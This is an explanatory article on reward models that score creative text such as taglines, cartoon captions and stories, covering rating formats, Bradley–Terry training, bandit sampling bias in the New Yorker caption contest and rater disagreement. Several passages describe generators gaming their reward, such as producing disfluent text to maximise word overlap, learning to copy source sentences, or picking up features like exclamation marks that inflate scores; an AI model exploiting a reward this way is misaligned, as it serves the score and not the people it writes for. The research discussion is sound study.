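# Trained evaluators as rewards for taglines and other creative text, and how they fail

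## A model that scores creative writing: the idea and its parts

A trained evaluator is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of writing and returns a number that predicts how much people would like it. Developers build one from third-party ratings, which are scores, choices between two versions, votes or clicks from people who neither wrote nor commissioned the text. They then use the number to sort candidates, the texts that a second model, the generator, writes for the same brief. The generator is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Research papers usually call the evaluator a *reward model* because its score can also serve as the reward when developers train the generator further. The method suits writing that is short and hard to grade, such as taglines, advertising copy, cartoon captions, jokes and short stories.

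### One tagline, from brief to choice

In this invented example, a second-hand bookshop wants a tagline for its window. The owner writes a brief asking for at most eight words that make passers-by want to come in. The generator produces four candidates, one of which is "Every book deserves a second reader". The evaluator, trained earlier on readers' ratings of other taglines, takes the brief and this candidate as input and returns a score of 1.2. It scores the other three the same way. A few lines of code pick the tagline with the highest score, and it goes in the window without any person having judged the candidates.

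Now suppose the owner gets suspicious and pays a panel of readers to rate all four lines out of 5.

| | Tagline | Readers' mean rating (out of 5) | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Every book deserves a second reader" | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| B | "Good books, gently used" | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| C | "Read it again for the first time" | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| D | "Books! Incredible, unforgettable books!" | 2.1 | 1.5 |

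The evaluator picks D, which readers like least by a wide margin. The two columns are on different scales, so D's 1.5 does not mean 1.5 out of 5. An evaluator's score typically has no natural zero, so only the difference between two scores for the same brief is meaningful. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns that difference into the probability that a reader prefers one text to the other.

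The evaluator mostly fails to rank the four taglines as readers do. Readers have a preference in five of the six possible pairs, since A and C tie, and its scores match their preference in only one, A over B. Four taglines are too few to judge an evaluator in general, which requires its rate of agreement with readers over thousands of pairs.

The gaps between the evaluator's scores don't reliably match readers' preferences here. A leads B by 0.3 on the evaluator's scale, and readers slightly prefer A. D leads A by the same 0.3, but readers rate D 1.8 points lower than A. The evaluator scores A and C 0.9 apart, but readers rate them equally. An owner who treated a large gap as conclusive and a small one as a near tie would misjudge both A against C and D against A.

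If the shop only uses the model to choose among four fixed candidates, a bad score can put just one silly tagline in the window. If it instead trains the generator to write taglines that score higher, whatever earned D its 1.5 may start to appear in every line, perhaps the exclamation marks, the superlatives or the repetition of "books".

A judge that ranks stories more accurately may not be a better reward for training a story generator. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of story judge at several sizes, one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and one that answers at once. The reasoning judges matched the reference labels more often at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train story generators, the quick-answer judges produced the higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons.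 The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The quality scores also came from another model, trained on Reddit votes, rather than from human readers. Even with these limits, the result is reason enough to evaluate a judge's ranking accuracy and its usefulness in training separately.

### Why creative text invites the method

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a learned score. A short program compares the answer with the known one, or runs the code to see whether it works, and the pass or fail result becomes the training signal. *StoryAlign* (2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in both fields, but notes that writing has no standard solutions. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) likewise observes that writers given the same prompt can produce different and equally valid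 stories. Taglines A and C, for example, have no words in common, but readers like them equally.

Older automatic measures do not solve this problem. BLEU and ROUGE, which were designed for translation and summarisation, count how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. That works only if the text should resemble the reference, and a tagline that closely resembles an existing one is a bad tagline.

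The other reason is that writing candidates now takes almost no effort. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) had three commercial language models write slogans of at most six words for a smartphone, a soda and a blood-donation campaign, in pools of 150. Across all the prompting methods compared, the final pools held 16,200 slogans. For a human baseline, *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) collected smartphone slogans from 95 people and ended up with 659, about seven each.

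Reading and judging have not sped up in the same way. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) had 1,168 people rate 40 display advertisements each, so that every advertisement would get at least three ratings. The median rater took 16.47 minutes, or about 25 seconds per advertisement. If the average was close to the median, the rating took about 320 hours in total. Three ratings is also a small number for a quality people disagree about as much as creativity. *Leveraging Large Models to Evaluate Novel Content* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each advertising image in order to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average.

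Expert judgement costs even more. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid professional writers $100 each to rank ten sets of three paragraphs. Three writers ranked every set, so each set cost $30.

Their study also demonstrates the whole process from brief to final choice, and some of its briefs were for product marketing. The evaluator was trained on about a thousand machine-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. For each new brief, a language model wrote a first draft and a specially trained editing model wrote 20 revisions. The evaluator scored all of these, and nine writers then ranked the top-scoring revision against a randomly chosen revision and the first draft. The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58 (1 is best), the random one 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. The top-scoring revision also ranked best within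 each category: marketing copy, fiction and non-fiction. If anything, the comparison with the random revision understates the evaluator's benefit, because the team had already discarded revisions that scored below the first draft. The study used paragraphs, though, and a tagline gives an evaluator far fewer words to assess.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of training a system on a learned model of human preference came from work on video games and simulated robots in 2017. By then, language researchers had been using other rewards for some years, mostly scores for word overlap. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that generators trained on those scores could write disfluent text that maximised the overlap.

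Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI combined the two lines of work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). One of their tasks was purely about style. They gave GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, a short passage from a book and had it write four continuations of about a sentence each. Hired labellers picked the best one, meaning the most positive and happy in one version of the task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The team asked for a choice rather than a score because, in early trials, people had trouble giving consistent marks on a fine scale. They trained a reward model on the choices, then adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

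The training needed surprisingly little data. When the model was adjusted using 5,000 of these four-way choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. Four times as many choices brought no clear gain. For happy text, the team also tried replacing the human choices with a ready-made classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases, which suggests that an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier may also be a weak way to score taglines.

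The final judges came from the same labelling service that supplied the training choices, a weakness that matters for all later work built on these results. Ziegler and colleagues themselves call this perilous. A high win rate shows that the model fits those labellers, but not whether the labellers were measuring the right thing.

### What an evaluator is easily confused with

A *prompted judge* is a general language model that is asked which of two texts is better but hasn't been trained on ratings for the task. It can be hard to tell from a trained evaluator, since some evaluators also answer in words. Fein and colleagues trained one kind that returns a number and another that replies "A" or "B". Their best evaluator, trained on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, agreed with readers' votes on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for the best prompted judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

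Chakrabarty and colleagues found a much wider gap on their own benchmark of paragraphs and longer texts, where their evaluator scored 74.3% and a prompted GPT-4o scored 40.9%. GPT-4o fell below the 50% expected from guessing largely because it tended to choose machine-written text over human writing. Showing it five worked examples raised its score to 54.3%. All these prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The safer conclusion is that an evaluator draws on the recorded taste of a particular set of raters, while a prompted judge draws on a general idea of good writing.

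The choice of raters and of what they rate therefore matters a great deal, and a bookshop can't assume that a reward model it downloads can judge taglines. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested a reward model that other developers had trained for general assistant work. It scores 93% on a standard test of that work but got only 60.5% on writing quality. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on pairs of creative texts that were alike in length and free of grammatical and factual errors. Reward models with a plain numerical output failed systematically, and prompted judges were also unreliable.

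An *automatic check* tests for something narrower. Code can count the words in a tagline or look for the shop's name, and a person can verify a claim such as "open since 1974". Ziegler and colleagues used such a check alongside their learned reward: a continuation with no full stop in the right place got a fixed score of −1, however positive its tone. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired an evaluator trained on 200,000 human choices with a separate pass-or-fail test of whether the text obeyed every instruction in the brief. A prompted language model ran that test, so even a "rule" check can involve some judgement.

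Ibrahim and colleagues scored their slogans by how often two- and three-word phrases recurred across the pool. This catches boilerplate, but they state that such measures do not replace experts or users. All four of the bookshop's lines keep to the eight-word limit, so a length check cannot distinguish D from A.

Finally, the *client's own taste* is separate from the readers' ratings. The owner may love "Good books, gently used" because it tells people what the shop sells, but the ratings don't record that. Ziegler and colleagues measured a similar gap in their own project. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers 38% of the time on happy continuations and 46% on one of two summarisation tasks. Guessing would give 25% agreement. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the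 trained models matched the labellers, whose preferences "did not always match our own". In summarisation, the labellers favoured sentences copied whole from the source, and the models learned to copy.

The same raters can favour different lines depending on the question they are asked. *Recontextualizing Famous Quotes for Brand Slogan Generation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed ten people slogans from four systems for a series of brands, each with an intended emotional tone such as joy or trust. The raters chose slogans from the system that reworks famous quotations most often when asked which slogan caught their attention first (59 of 200 choices). They chose that system's slogans least often when asked which best fitted the intended tone (43 of 200). With only ten raters, those margins could partly be luck. But a client still has to choose between the two questions before collecting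 ratings, because the evaluator will learn to predict the answers to whichever question the raters were asked.

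## What third-party ratings measure

The form of the raters' answers matters as much as the wording of the question. Ratings of creative text mostly take one of four forms.

| | What the rater sees | What the rating records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a scale | One text and a question about it | How good this person thinks it is, in steps the researcher chose | Differences smaller than one step |
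| Choice between two texts | Two texts for the same brief | Which one is better | How much better, and whether either is any good |
| Community vote | Whatever the site displays, often with the votes so far | That a member cared enough to vote | Readers who moved on, and texts that few people saw |
| Click | An advertisement, picture included, amid other content | A single action | The reason for it, and the opinion of everyone who didn't click |

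### Scales, choices, votes and clicks

A scale lets raters report that every candidate is poor, but people use scales differently. Suppose one reader gives the bookshop's taglines A, B and D marks of 5, 4 and 3, while a stricter reader gives them 3, 2 and 1. They agree on the order, but the first reader's mark for B is higher than the second reader's mark for A. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, handled this by subtracting each reader's lowest mark and dividing by the gap between that reader's highest and lowest marks. This turns both sets above into 1, 0.5 and 0, so the rescaled marks no longer show which reader liked the taglines more overall.

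A choice between two texts avoids the problem, but it also discards the strength of the preference. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, collected 11,012 choices from 678 working advertising creatives, who compared marketing ideas that language models had produced for 100 brands. The highest-rated model beat the lowest only about 61% of the time. That could mean the creatives found most pairs about equally good and picked almost at random. It could also mean they had strong preferences that pointed in opposite directions. The choices alone can't settle which. (All three researchers work at Springboards.ai, an AI vendor.)

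People who vote on a website aren't answering a researcher's question, and their votes partly depend on things outside the text. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including magazine editors' picks, prizes and upvotes on jokes and stories. Before modelling the judgements, they screened out predictors unrelated to quality, such as the time of day a text was posted.

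They then compared a model given only written criteria and simple checks with one that also learns from the texts. The second model's advantage was largest for community votes and smallest for experts' selections, and it tended to grow with the number of people judging. The team claims to have ruled out several explanations for the difference other than unspoken taste, but not to have proved that taste is the cause. For a client, this means an evaluator trained on votes might predict them well without anyone being able to say what it rewards.

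Clicks are further still from opinions. Someone who smiles at a tagline and keeps scrolling counts the same as someone who never looked.

All four forms miss some things that matter to a client, such as fit to the brand and originality across a campaign, unless a researcher specifically checks for them. A rater can't judge whether "Good books, gently used" suits the shop without knowing something about the shop, and voters and clickers have rarely read the brief. Each rating covers only one line or one pair, so if the owner orders twenty taglines for a year of window displays, twenty variations on "second reader" could each earn 3.9 out of 5 despite their similarity.

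Memory is harder to measure because raters usually answer within moments of reading. To learn whether people remember a tagline, researchers would have to question the same people a week later. This isn't possible with the public data from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest, because NEXT, the system that collects the votes, gives participants a new ID at every visit, so a returning participant looks like a new one.

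Asking raters a separate question can recover part of what is missing. The contest's documentation, nextml's *Crowdsourcing interface*, describes one week, contest 560, when the site asked how original a caption was as well as how funny. The summary file of originality answers still has columns headed "funny", "somewhat funny" and "unfunny". Anyone who trained an evaluator on that file without reading the documentation would mistake an originality evaluator for a humour evaluator. Even when correctly labelled, these ratings measure only how original a caption seems by itself, so they are little help in judging a set of twenty captions.

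### How the caption contest collects its ratings

Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in about 6,000 suggestions. The editors pick three finalists. Separately, visitors to a voting page see one caption at a time under the cartoon and rate it "funny" (3), "somewhat funny" (2) or "unfunny" (1). In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released 284 million of these ratings, covering 2.2 million captions from 365 contests. Researchers have used them to train both caption generators and evaluators.

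The total averages about 129 ratings per caption, but the site doesn't spread them evenly. It uses a *bandit algorithm*, named after the problem of a gambler who must divide his coins between testing new slot machines and playing the one that has paid best. Here each caption is a machine and each rating is a coin. The algorithm tracks each caption's average rating and a margin of uncertainty around it, which shrinks as ratings come in. It favours captions whose average, allowing for that margin, could still be among the best. A caption that starts with a string of "unfunny" ratings is soon shown only rarely.

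As a result, captions in the top 5% get about 821 ratings each and those in the bottom half about 85, so the two groups receive roughly the same number of ratings in total. This is sensible for a magazine that wants to find the funniest caption, but less so for training an evaluator to recognise mediocre ones.

The first consequence is that some captions' averages are more precise than others. If individual ratings typically vary by 0.7 points around a caption's average, the 95% margin of error, assuming a simple random sample, is about 0.05 points with 821 ratings and about 0.15 with 85. Thousands of captions in the lower half have scores within a narrow range, so the order of two neighbours there is close to random, and an evaluator trained on such pairs would be learning noise.

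To get more reliable labels, researchers pair captions from well-separated ranks. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) matched captions ranked 1 to 10 against captions ranked 1,000 to 1,009, and captions ranked 30 to 39 against captions ranked 300 to 309. This method leaves out close calls, which a client choosing among four decent taglines is likely to face. The contest's organisers also faced close calls among the top captions. In contests 508 and 509, they spent the second half of the week on the leading 25 captions and asked voters to choose between pairs of captions as well as rate single ones.

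The second consequence is that the averages are biased. Suppose half of all readers find a caption funny (3 points) and half find it unfunny (1 point), so that its true average is 2. A crude bandit shows it to one reader, and to a second only if the first found it funny. Half the time the first reader finds it unfunny, and the caption finishes with an average of 1. Otherwise, the second rating brings the average to 3 or 2 with equal probability. The expected average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 1.75. This is below 2 because a low first rating ends the test, while a high one leads to a second rating that may lower the average.

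Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the general formula for a caption picked out in advance:

bias = −Cov(average rating, number of ratings) ÷ expected number of ratings

The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.375 and the expected number of ratings is 1.5, which gives a bias of −0.25, the same shortfall as before. If the site showed every caption equally often, the covariance, and therefore the bias, would be zero.

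The winner is a different case, because it came out on top of thousands of captions and probably had some luck. Shin and colleagues show that picking the apparent best pushes its expected average up, which works against the downward effect. For lil'UCB, the bandit algorithm behind many of the earlier caption contests, they prove that the upward effect is larger when the algorithm runs until it picks a winner. The contest follows a weekly timetable instead, so the proof doesn't carry over exactly. Still, an evaluator trained on the raw averages probably learns from a somewhat exaggerated gap between the winners and the rest.

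The size of the exaggeration is harder to determine. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) notes that earlier work had established the direction of the sampling bias, but not its size under widely used algorithms. It derives the size for algorithms that meet a stability condition. It also warns that adaptive sampling can distort the usual confidence intervals and significance tests, and this warning applies to simple margins like the two above.

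Showing some captions at random would avoid this bias. The maintainers of the NEXT data regard the randomly collected ratings as unbiased and the adaptive ones as biased. But according to nextml, only 25 contests had any non-adaptive sampling (numbers 497 to 519, 540 and 559). Only two of these fall between contests 530 and 895, the run that Zhou and colleagues describe, so nearly all of that run has no random sample to check the adaptive averages against.

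### Whose taste the ratings record

Voters in the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest rate captions on the magazine's website for fun. The magazine's editors are another audience, and *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), a set of tests built on the contest, treats the two groups separately. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues added a third group, crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks.

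A former *New Yorker* cartoon editor and crowd workers compared groups of captions. The editor correctly distinguished the top-ranked group from a middling one 94% of the time, while the workers did so less than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The editor preferred captions by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, to the top human captions in 1.6% of comparisons, while the workers preferred them in about 35%.

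The editor predicted the votes of thousands of amateurs much better than the paid workers did, so the difference between the editor and the workers isn't one of refined versus popular taste. The workers may have had a different sense of humour, or they may have been less interested in the task. In either case, paying strangers to rate captions doesn't recreate the magazine's audience. One editor is a tiny sample, though, and Robert Mankoff, who created the contest and once ran the magazine's cartoon department, co-wrote the study. The result for Claude 3 Opus is also weak evidence about the models of 2026.

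Single captions are harder to judge than groups. Zhou and colleagues asked five well-known people connected to the contest, including cartoonists and editors, to pick the funnier of two captions in each of 50 contests. When the captions were ranked 1st and 1,000th, the experts agreed with the voters 78% of the time on average, and Mankoff did best, with 85%. When they were ranked 30th and 300th, the average fell to 62% and Mankoff's score to 68%. Even these experts can't reliably match the voters' finer distinctions.

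In newer studies of prose, the split between expert and lay readers depends on how developers produced the machine text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, written either by language models or by writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual American degree for creative writers. Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the excerpts without knowing which were which.

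When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers chose the machine's excerpt as better written in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, both groups favoured its excerpts. In their statistical model, MFA readers had a 58% chance of choosing the machine's excerpt for quality, and general readers had a 70% chance. So the MFA readers objected to the clichés and other habits of the prompted models, which the general readers didn't penalise, rather than to machine writing in general.

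*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) looked at the reasons judges gave. It has a very similar design and two of the same authors, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its 131 lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often chose an excerpt because it was "easier to follow". The 28 experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A tagline has no room for most of what the experts cared about, which is one reason not to apply their verdicts directly to advertising. Cliché is still a problem in taglines, though, and an evaluator trained on ratings from readers who don't mind it is unlikely to learn to mark it down.

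### Noise or taste?

Raters also disagree within each group. A common measure of agreement is *kappa*, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Chakrabarty and colleagues had readers compare the quality of prompted machine text with that of human text, and found a kappa of 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08 among general readers. If the two possible answers are equally common, two MFA readers would agree about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%.

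This limits how often any evaluator can agree with individual readers. Suppose, for simplicity, that every pair of excerpts divides general readers to the same degree. A kappa of 0.08 then means that about 64% of them prefer the more popular excerpt in each pair. An evaluator that always picked that excerpt would still disagree with about 36% of readers. For MFA readers, the same calculation limits agreement to about 82%.

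Weak agreement also makes small panels unreliable. When readers split 64–36 between two texts, a majority of three readers picks the less popular one about 30% of the time. A panel of several hundred would almost never make that mistake. Developers with a fixed budget for ratings therefore have to choose between many texts with unreliable labels and fewer texts with reliable ones.

Adding raters helps only if their disagreement is noise around a shared opinion. A majority vote of the five caption experts agreed with the contest's voters on 84% of the easier pairs, compared with 78% for the average expert. Some of the experts' disagreement seems to have been noise, although with 50 pairs the improvement could be luck.

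Marco and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about fiction is taste, which pooling ratings would only obscure. They used five existing collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict that reader's preferences and noted which features it relied on. The readers fell into two clusters, which the method formed without using their backgrounds. Preferences depended more on readability and rich language in the first cluster, mostly lay readers, and more on themes, rhetorical variety and emotional movement in the second, mostly critics and professional writers. Literature students were spread over both.

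Across the collections, readers' preference for machine-written stories ranged from 2% to 58%. Much of that range can't be attributed to the readers, because the texts differed too. The 58% came from business students comparing a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while the 2% came from experts comparing language models' stories with ones published in *The New Yorker*. Each reader also read texts from only one collection, so the two clusters may partly reflect what people were given to read. In the MFA study, both kinds of reader judged the same texts and the two groups still disagreed, so at least some of the disagreement is due to taste.

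### The case against the average

If tastes differ, an average can favour a text that nobody loves. For example, 100 people might rate two lines on the caption contest's scale, from 1 ("unfunny") to 3 ("funny"). All 100 call the first line "somewhat funny", so it averages 2. The second gets 45 votes for "funny" and 55 for "unfunny", so it averages 1.9. The first line wins, although nobody rated it "funny". Asking people to choose between the two wouldn't help, because the first line would still win by 55 to 45.

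Critics of machine prose seem to describe writing like the first line. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", and points out that great writing tends to be none of these. An evaluator trained on average ratings could push a generator further toward this voice, since a line that delights some people and irritates others gets a lower average than one that bothers nobody.

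The caption contest is some evidence against the strong version of this argument, that averaging ratings always selects for blandness. The contest ranks captions by their average rating, and an experienced editor still recognised the top captions as better nearly every time. But its voters enjoy the form, and the worry seems better founded for raters who are indifferent to what they read.

An advertiser can also reply that the advertisement is meant for the average reader. Everyone who walks past the bookshop sees its window, including the 55 who would find the second line unfunny, and the owner doesn't want to annoy them. A panel of MFA graduates would be bad at predicting how these people react. For a bank or a supermarket, which sells to nearly everyone and has a reputation to protect, a line that nobody minds may be the right choice.

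That reply is weaker for a small shop than for a supermarket, because the bookshop needs only a few of 100 passers-by to come in, not mild approval from all of them. If only people who find a line funny come in, the second line could bring in up to 45 and the first none. In that case, the share of top marks is useful and the average is close to irrelevant. The owner can calculate either figure if the panel's answers are stored as separate counts of "funny", "somewhat funny" and "unfunny", as in the caption contest's summary files. If the owner keeps only the averages, an evaluator trained on them can't learn which lines some people found funny.

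## How ratings are turned into a score

The bookshop owner now has four taglines and a panel's ratings of them. The owner could use the best-rated one, but would need another panel for the next brief. An evaluator is worth training because it can score taglines that nobody has rated. To build one, developers usually turn the ratings into pairs of taglines, with one rated higher than the other. They then train a language model to output a single score for each tagline, adjusting it until it tends to give the higher-rated tagline in each pair the higher score.

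### From a table to a trained evaluator

The developer leaves out the tied pair, A and C, and records a winner and a loser for each of the other five: A over B, C over B, and each of A, B and C over D. Both lines in a pair answer the same brief, because a rater comparing a bookshop's tagline with a dentist's might just prefer bookshops. A real training set includes pairs from many briefs. Developers can also use clicks to decide which of two advertisements wins, as Meta has done.

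An evaluator starts as a language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one. When the model writes, its last layer turns the newest list into probabilities for the next token. The developer replaces that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the standard design. The evaluators in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) take their score from the token that marks the end of the text, because by then the model has processed the brief and the whole answer.

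Zhang and colleagues built their caption evaluator by adapting an existing reward model. The choice of starting model hardly mattered, since the seven they compared came within two percentage points of one another. They gave the evaluator the caption, a written description of the scene, a note on what was odd about it, and a list of the people and objects, but not the cartoon itself.

The new layer's scores mean nothing until training ties them to the raters' choices. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text a positive strength, p:

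P(A preferred to B) = p_A ÷ (p_A + p_B)

If A is twice as strong as B, two readers in three choose A. A network's output can be negative, so developers set each strength to e raised to the power of the score, s. The formula then becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the *logistic function* of the score difference. It equals 50% when the scores are level and rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. The bookshop's evaluator gave A 1.2 and B 0.9, so their strengths are 3.32 and 2.46, and 3.32 ÷ (3.32 + 2.46) is 0.574. A gap of 0.3 implies that 57% of readers prefer A. A gap of 1 would imply 73%, and a gap of 3 95%.

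Training needs one more formula, the *loss*, which measures how badly the scores fit the choices. For each pair it is:

loss = −ln P(winner preferred to loser)

A pair costs nothing if the evaluator gives the winner a probability of 100%, and 0.69 if it gives 50%. The cost of a confident mistake has no upper limit. For the bookshop's five pairs, the losses are:

| Readers' preference | Winner's score minus loser's | Implied probability | Loss |
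|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 |
| A over D | −0.3 | 43% | 0.85 |
| B over D | −0.6 | 35% | 1.04 |
| C over B | −0.6 | 35% | 1.04 |
| C over D | −1.2 | 23% | 1.46 |

The average loss is 0.99, so this evaluator does worse than one that gives every tagline the same score. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with more pairs. Worse mistakes produce larger corrections, so the C-over-D pair pushes its two scores apart nearly twice as hard as the A-over-B pair does.

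The program corrects D's score by changing the model's weights, which also changes the scores of taglines that the model represents similarly. If the similarity is in the exclamation marks, other lines with exclamation marks lose points too. This lets the evaluator score lines that weren't in its training data, but it can also lead it to score them on the wrong features.

These ideas were already familiar to statisticians. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts that researchers let strength depend on an item's features as early as 1973, and that in 1988 one of them treated the model as a special case of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The theory is less settled for neural networks. Existing results on neural logistic regression don't apply directly, because an evaluator passes both texts through the same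 network.

The meaning of the 57% also depends on where the pairs came from. If each pair records one reader's choice, the evaluator can learn what share of readers prefers A. The owner's pairs come from average ratings and record only which text had the higher average, not by how much. The loss would be lowest if the evaluator were certain about every pair, so here 57% is closer to its confidence that A had the higher average. A separate calibration test is needed to check whether such percentages match readers' real choices.

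### Why a score means little by itself

Suppose someone adds 10 to every score for the bookshop brief. A now has 11.2 and B has 10.9, but the difference is still 0.3:

(s_A + c) − (s_B + c) = s_A − s_B

*Poolwise* (2026) shows that adding any constant to the scores of all the answers to a brief does not change the Bradley–Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy or the ranking within that brief. Training on pairs therefore does not determine the constant, which can differ from brief to brief.

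If the best line for a bakery scores 2.0 and the best line for a bookshop scores 1.2, the bakery doesn't necessarily have the better tagline. An advertising agency with fifty briefs can't safely send every line below 1.0 back to a copywriter, because that cutoff may be strict for one client and lax for another. The agency can compare two generators by their average scores only if both wrote the same number of lines for each brief, because the constant in each brief's scores then cancels out.

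The loss doesn't ensure that scores are comparable across briefs, though they may turn out to be roughly comparable in practice because the same weights score every brief. *Poolwise* shows that differences between briefs could account for anything from zero to just under 100% of the variation in scores without changing the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the results of using it, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute value.

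An agency that needs comparable scores could ask raters to compare lines from different briefs, but their choices might reflect how much they like the subject, such as dentists, rather than how good the line is. It could also train the evaluator directly on the ratings.

### Ratings or pairs

In *regression*, the evaluator predicts ratings directly. The loss is simpler, just the squared difference between the evaluator's score and the readers' mean rating, which is 3.9 for tagline A. Adding 10 to every score would now greatly increase the loss, so the scores stay on the readers' scale. Regression also uses information that plain pairs leave out, namely the tie between A and C and the margins by which A beat D (1.8 points) and B (only 0.3).

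A regression evaluator inherits the weaknesses of rating scales. If the panel that rated the bakery's taglines happened to be generous, the evaluator may learn that bakery taglines are better. *UniCreative* (2026), a study of training models for creative writing, argues that a mark such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that comparisons are less affected by some briefs being harder than others.

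A fair test of the two methods needs ratings and choices for the same texts, but public datasets used to offer only one or the other. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected choices between answers that people had already rated. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), that first comparison found the two methods about equal in very large models. The 2025 paper compared them on the same data with a wider pool of models, and regression performed much better.

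This doesn't settle the matter for taglines. The data comes from general assistant work. The pairs also leave out answers that the annotators couldn't tell apart, so the regression models had some information that the models trained on pairs lacked.

Developers can also combine the methods. The evaluators in *HelpSteer3-Preference* learned from pairs, using a loss that gives more weight to pairs where the rater's preference was strong. Earlier work had found that this weighted loss beat both the unweighted loss and a version that requires a wider score gap for stronger preferences.

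Both methods give each text a single number, which hides disagreement among readers just as an average rating does. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each text a spread of possible scores and proves that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this approach.

Giving each tagline a single score also assumes that preferences fit a single ranking. Suppose one reader ranks three taglines A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three taglines the same score.

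### How clear a preference must be

Average ratings are uncertain, so some pairs carry the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair of captions only if their average ratings were at least three standard deviations apart:

difference in average rating ≥ 3 × √(SD₁² + SD₂²)

The study describes SD as the standard deviation of the raters' scores, but it must mean the standard error of each caption's average, which shrinks as ratings come in. If SD meant the spread of individual ratings, a spread of 0.7 points would make the rule require a difference of 2.97 on a scale where the largest possible difference is 2. Using standard errors, with the same 0.7-point spread, a caption with 821 ratings would have to beat one with 85 by about 0.24 points.

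The team could be strict because some 6,000 captions make about 18 million pairs, and it needed only 1,000 per contest. The bookshop owner has five pairs. If 20 readers rated each tagline and individual ratings varied by 1 point, the rule would require a difference of 0.95. The owner could then keep only the three pairs that include D, and an evaluator trained on them would learn to avoid lines like D but not how to choose among A, B and C. To keep the pair in which A beats B, the owner would need about 200 readers.

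### Pairs without raters

When ratings are scarce, developers sometimes manufacture the pairs. The story evaluator in *StoryAlign* learned from roughly 100,000 of them, which came from four sources:

| Winner | Loser | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human story with more readers | Human story of a similar kind with fewer readers | About 6,000 |
| Human story | A language model's deliberately damaged rewrite | About 30,000 |
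| Continuation by a model that had seen the author's own | Continuation by a model that had not | About 10,000 |
| Machine story that another model preferred, or that a larger model wrote | The other machine story | The rest, about 54,000 |

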